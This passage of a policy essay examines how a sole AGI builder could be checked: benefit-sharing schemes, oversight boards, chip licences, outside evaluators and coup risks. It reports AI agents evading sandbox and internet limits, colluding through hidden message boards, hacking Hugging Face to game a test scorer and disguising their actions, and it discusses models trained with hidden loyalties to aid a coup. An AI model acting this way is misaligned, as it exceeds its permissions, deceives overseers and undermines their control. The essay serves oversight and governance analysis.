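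A stronger safeguard would let foreign countries stop the data centres. Suppose nine countries each have a secret key and regularly use it to sign a message, and the chips keep working only while at least four of these messages arrive. It would then take at least six countries staying silent to halt the company. The countries could use this power against a confiscation, though they might also use it to demand better terms.

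These measures would make breaking a promise more damaging to a government, but probably not enough to stop one that saw AGI as decisive in a war. It could seize the weights first and find other computers to run them. Storing copies abroad to discourage this would give spies more places to steal them from. The safeguards are most convincing against a government that wants money, since it has more to lose by frightening investors.

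### Sharing gains without owning the builder

Other countries can benefit from AGI without holding shares or votes in the builder.

| Method | How people benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Governments tax the profits and spend or give away the money | Voters in the host country may oppose paying foreigners |
| Guaranteed access | The builder provides its models free or at cost | The builder or its government can cut users off |
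| A separate fund | The fund receives the income and pays countries or individuals | Whoever controls the fund can change the payments |

Taxes are the simplest method, because governments already collect them. Bostrom suggests that if AGI created astronomical wealth, foreign aid worth a fraction of 1% of a country's GDP could make everyone rich. If the United States gave away 0.5% of its roughly $30 trillion GDP today, each person in the rest of the world would receive about $19 a year. That share would provide $1,900 each only if the economy grew a hundredfold.

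Private donations might work too if the gains were large enough. Bostrom calculates that an owner of 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by donating just one galaxy. But he warns that people may care about their relative position, and that such distant prospects might not reassure a country that fears losing the race. He thinks a visible stake in the company would reassure it more. A payment guaranteed by treaty might have much of the same effect.

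Taxing the profits could also conflict with his promise to investors not to impose confiscatory taxes. A later government might want more of the profits for people who own no shares, and investors would call that a breach. Setting the tax rate in law before the company sold its shares would be safer, because investors could factor it into the price.

Guaranteed access would give people something useful even if the builder made no profit. But a country whose hospitals and schools depended on a foreign model could suddenly lose access to it. Something similar happened with covid vaccines in 2021, when India restricted exports during a severe outbreak and COVAX, the programme for poorer countries, lost its main supplier for months. Giving each country its own copy of the weights would prevent a cut-off, but only models safe enough to release could be shared this way.

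A separate fund is the easiest method to combine with a sole builder. Part of it could work as in Alaska, where private companies pump the state's oil. A public fund invests some of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend, but it doesn't run the companies. The payments are not entirely secure, since the governor roughly halved them in 2016 during a budget crisis. Alaskans could vote against him, but foreign beneficiaries of an American AGI fund would have no such vote. A treaty could let their governments appoint some of the fund's trustees.

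The fund could receive the income from AGI and pay the builder a fixed budget. If AGI brought in $300 billion a year and the builder's budget were $100 billion, a two-month halt in sales would reduce the fund's income by $50 billion without reducing the builder's budget. The fund's beneficiaries might still press for an early restart, but they would have less reason to if the fund had saved enough in good years to keep paying them during the halt.

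## Who could check a sole builder?

A fixed budget gives a builder less reason to chase profits, but the builder's leaders may want power more than money. They would control the most capable AI, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable system to use against them.

### How a builder could escape control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could train a hidden loyalty into its models, so that military robots, for example, could pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or senior people could keep the best models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

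In a forum summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the same writers point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Aschenbrenner answered fears of a military coup by saying that officers would disobey an illegal order. That answer fails if AI does the officers' work and its developers have trained it to obey one person.

If only one project built AGI, hidden loyalties would be harder to find and the best models would be easier to keep private. Forethought adds that the project's closeness to the government would give it resources other than AI. For example, AI companies have no power to arrest their critics, but a government project might persuade officials to do so.

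Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the board governing an AGI project could become a world government without an election or a treaty. Someone has to decide which goals and rules an AGI follows, and the obvious choice is to let the board settle unclear cases and revise the rules. If AI research then sped up enough to produce superintelligence, the board might command systems that could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. This outcome depends on progress being very fast, lasting a long time and needing little help from outside the project, none of which is certain.

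The chance of stopping such a project from outside depends on who runs it.

| Builder | Who could stop it from outside | Main danger inside |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Its own government, which can watch it and take it over | The AI obeys the chief executive, who outwits or ignores the board |
| One government | Other countries, by threatening war or withholding parts for chip-making | The country becomes an autocracy |
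| Coalition of governments | Few others, if the coalition includes the whole chip industry | One member comes to dominate the rest |

Forethought concludes that the risk of an accidental world government makes a coalition of democracies more attractive, though not necessarily the best choice overall. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But the coalition's strength would protect it from everyone else, so its members would have to restrain one another. They would be unlikely to succeed if one of them held 52% of the votes, as the United States would in MacAskill's plan.

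### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, hold loosely to a best guess that centralising is "probably net bad". They could be wrong if, for example, the government failed to regulate a race between companies. Centralisation might also be inevitable, in which case it would be better to start early on a good version.

They also expect a well-run single project and well-regulated companies to go together, since both depend on a competent US government. Officials who couldn't write sensible rules for five companies would probably struggle to run a laboratory, so comparing a well-run single project with badly regulated companies, or the reverse, is misleading.

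Defenders of a single project can reply that private builders may concentrate power too. Once AI does most AI research, the leading company might get so far ahead that its competitors no longer matter. Its shareholders are a small part of society, and its chief executive might not obey even them. More companies also means more executives who could try to seize power.

Competition may not be enough to restrain an AI company, because rivals can restrain it only while their systems are nearly as good. Forethought suggests forcing the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. Selling the weights would limit the lead, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from. These rules are meant to help existing competitors keep up, so with a sole builder, somebody would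 first have to create competitors.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out checks for a US government project without taking a position on whether there should be one. The table compares these checks using the same questions for each. Some of the answers are inferences from the agencies she uses as models.

| Safeguard | Who appoints the people | What they can see | Can they stop a run? | Who can dismiss them |
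|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting triggers | Project hires the technical staff | Their own test results | No, they only report | Project managers |
| Emergency pause | Any staff member can ask; project appoints the person who acts | Whatever they notice at work | Yes, briefly | Project managers |
| Board | President, with the Senate's consent | As much as on-site contractors | Yes | Not specified |
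| Internal audit | Probably the president | Project records | No | Probably the president |
| Risk monitoring team | Probably the project | Evidence at each stage of development | No | Probably project leaders |
| Dissent panel | Not specified; internal auditors might serve | The case before it | Not specified | Not specified |

The technical staff would report every quarter. They would also report whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. The amount chosen would affect how often they reported. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

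On day 45, the engineer who found that the model could break into power stations could stop the run at once by telling a duty officer, whose job is to carry out such requests and who stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour she might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams, and within several more hours to the Board and a senior official. The president could also order a halt. But if the dispute reached the highest level, only the Board could restart the run.

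Restarting the run would take a supermajority of the Board. If the Board had five members and needed two-thirds of them, any two could keep the run stopped. The nuclear safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model allows no more than three of its five members to belong to one party, so under the same rule a restart would also need at least one vote from outside that party. This is a much stronger check than the inspector in a federal laboratory, whose halt the president could lift alone.

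The Board would also have to approve further work before and after pre-training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. The technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. The project would therefore stop if the Board could not agree, whereas work usually continues when inspectors disagree.

The Board's weak point is that a president could dismiss its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of her models, has commissioners with fixed terms, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. In January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by dismissing eight who sued, but she did not reinstate them. Congress would have to give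 the Board's members stronger protection than these officials had, and the courts would have to uphold it.

The risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it separate from the people who decide how much risk to accept, because they might shade an estimate to suit a decision they had already made. In a 1983 study, the National Research Council recommended separating the two tasks but not the staff, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staff too, but have the two groups meet every week. The risk team's estimates would be rough, since nobody has a reliable method for making them.

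As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dissenters would have a panel of three technical experts, ideally from outside their chain of command, and a right of appeal. The scientists who signed Szilard's petition had neither. But if the project's director chose the panel and heard the appeal, dissenters would be only slightly better off than Szilard was.

These safeguards mainly help leaders who want to avoid an accident hear about the danger in time. Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly excludes the concentration of power from her study. She does want a plan for responding to a coup by people inside the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or the army. Such a plan would help against a rogue director, but much less against a president who commanded both the project and the army.

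Her rules would also slow the project considerably. She acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so strict compliance would probably require pauses. A government that founded the project to beat China would then have a strong reason to change the rules.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can learn after an accident at a private developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both limits, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face to help them cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

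OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt, incidentally erasing the board, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had built another board. This supports the case for Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting triggers, because OpenAI had the warning six weeks before the attack but did not get it to the right people.

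Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before the developer, OpenAI, knew it had caused the attack. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its report, OpenAI describes the whole sequence of events from May, the security failures and its plans to prevent another attack. It also explains that during these tests it was not running the safeguards it uses for customers or its monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

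The outsiders looked much more closely at the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI describes a search for answers online as a primary driver, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least 7% of the transcripts they examined contained actions the agents had disguised. These were small tests, but an inspector who relies on a builder's logs needs to know that the builder's models can falsify them.

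METR has described what a thorough investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI got some of what METR described.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
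| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None |

OpenAI agreed on the questions for the outside investigation and limited it largely to 7–13 July, which left out the earlier message boards and the later break-in to OpenAI's network. OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation. The outside investigators could not test OpenAI's estimate that better monitoring would have caught the attack, though it may well be right.

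The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators could disclose whether it had removed anything important. They noted one gap, in what they were told about how the main model had been trained and used. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of free computing. Since that model had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

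In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the investigation's restrictive terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have. Those investigators don't need an airline's invitation. The comparison is apt because a company that can refuse an investigation can also limit what it covers.

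### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. Negotiations were difficult, and as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

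Ten days later Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need permission to publish.

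OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of what Sam Altman had promised.

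Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make any evaluator's interviews less useful.

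Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, is a business partner that Anthropic will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so that sum isn't simply a fee to Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

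These arrangements give outsiders a far better view than they had in July. But the companies choose the evaluators, and the published terms don't include the power to stop a training run. Apollo's assignment also has a gap that matters for a sole builder. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a model trained to help the developer's leaders seize power would be following those intentions.

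### Which checks would survive?

Most outside scrutiny today relies on companies competing with one another and obeying laws they didn't write, but a sole builder might have no competitors and might not obey such laws.

| Check | If the builder wrote the rules | If it had no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can pause a run | Builder could withdraw the right | Survives, but staff who lose their jobs have nowhere similar to work |
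| Board with powers from Congress | Survives if only Congress can change them | Survives, but has fewer independent experts to recruit |
| Audit and risk teams | Builder could narrow their work | Survive |
| Embedded evaluators | Builder could choose them and limit what they publish | Become dependent on one developer for access |
| Victims of an accident | Can still speak publicly | Can still speak, if they know what happened |
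| Rival developers | Could still expose abuse, if the builder's rules let them continue | Gone |

Competition helped the evaluators get access, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. Evaluators who work with several developers can also compare their practices, and can keep working if they lose access to one of them. METR would have more to lose by criticising the only developer in the world.

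Without rivals, inspectors would also depend on the builder's AI. The investigators at OpenAI needed a model to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. If there were several developers, inspectors could in principle use a competitor's model to check for lies. With a sole builder, they would have to trust one of its models or use a weaker one from before the monopoly. The older model is the safer choice, though it might miss a deception by a much newer one.

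Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one hidden loyalty can't compromise all of them. If there were only one builder, governments couldn't do this for the most capable models. The builder could still follow their advice to share its best systems with several outside groups, such as Congress, the courts and independent laboratories. Those groups would need enough access to study the models, and enough computing power to use them without asking the builder.

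### Could a superhuman builder ignore every check?

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. If the project already had AI that could defeat every army and control every computer, no formal check would stop it, including a court order or a vote by its member states.

But a builder doesn't begin with that power. For some time it needs chips, electricity, money and people, which outsiders can withhold. A check has to work during that period, while breaking the rules would still harm the builder and it might lose a conflict over them. The objection is therefore strongest against plans that let a project reach superintelligence first and settle its constitution afterwards.

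It is also stronger if progress is sudden. If AI sped up research thirtyfold, to use Hastings-Woodhouse's example, a board that met monthly would face about two and a half years' worth of progress at each meeting. She proposes a hard limit on how much AI may accelerate the project's research, so that people can keep up. This may be the most important of her rules for a sole builder, because the other checks need time to work. It is also one of the hardest to keep if a foreign rival has no such limit.

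Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the project's leaders ordered it. This would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire. But anyone who could retrain the model could remove the refusal, so an outside body would have to approve changes to the model and test the result. That body would also need to check both the training data and the finished model for hidden loyalties.

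### Hardware, stages and expiry dates

Physical control over the chips would be harder to ignore than a board's vote. MacAskill's kill switches and Bostrom's signed messages would both let several countries stop a data centre. But these controls conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks to protect the model. That rules out a remote switch, so even the president would have to ask someone inside to stop the run.

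An expiring licence could avoid this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND proposal for chips that work only with a valid licence. Each licence could last a month, and a courier could carry the new code into the building. The chips would stop unless enough independent authorities agreed to renew the licence. At thirty times today's pace, though, a month would be too long. The authorities would have to renew the licence every day to limit the builder to a month's worth of progress at today's pace between approvals.

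Such chips may take several years to develop, and a builder would probably already own many without the lock. A superhuman model might also break the lock, or the builder could use AI to design and make its own chips, which would remove the outsiders' leverage. The licence would therefore be most useful early, and inspectors would need to check that the builder wasn't collecting unlocked chips elsewhere.

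Granting authority in stages would reduce how much trust is needed at any one time. Congress or the member states could authorise one training run and examine how the builder behaved before deciding on the next. Hastings-Woodhouse's Board would do something similar for each model. But the builder would grow stronger with each approval, so a stage should end with outsiders regaining control of something the builder needs, such as chips or money. A good record under close supervision is also weak evidence of what leaders would do once they no longer needed permission.

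An expiry date for the whole project would guard against a temporary arrangement becoming permanent. Forethought recommends interim rules, partly because people may design better ones with AGI's help. It also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. If votes followed population, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed shares would prevent that, though they could become very unfair if the real populations changed.

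What happens when the builder's authority expires matters more than the expiry date. If the old rules continue until everyone agrees on new ones, the members who benefit from them can refuse to agree, whereas ending the builder's authority automatically gives those members a reason to negotiate. The chip licences should end on the same day, because a builder with working chips could otherwise carry on without authority. The date would also have to fall before the builder could manage without anyone else's cooperation. Nobody can reliably predict when that will be, so a short term that members can renew is safer than a long one they may be unable to end.
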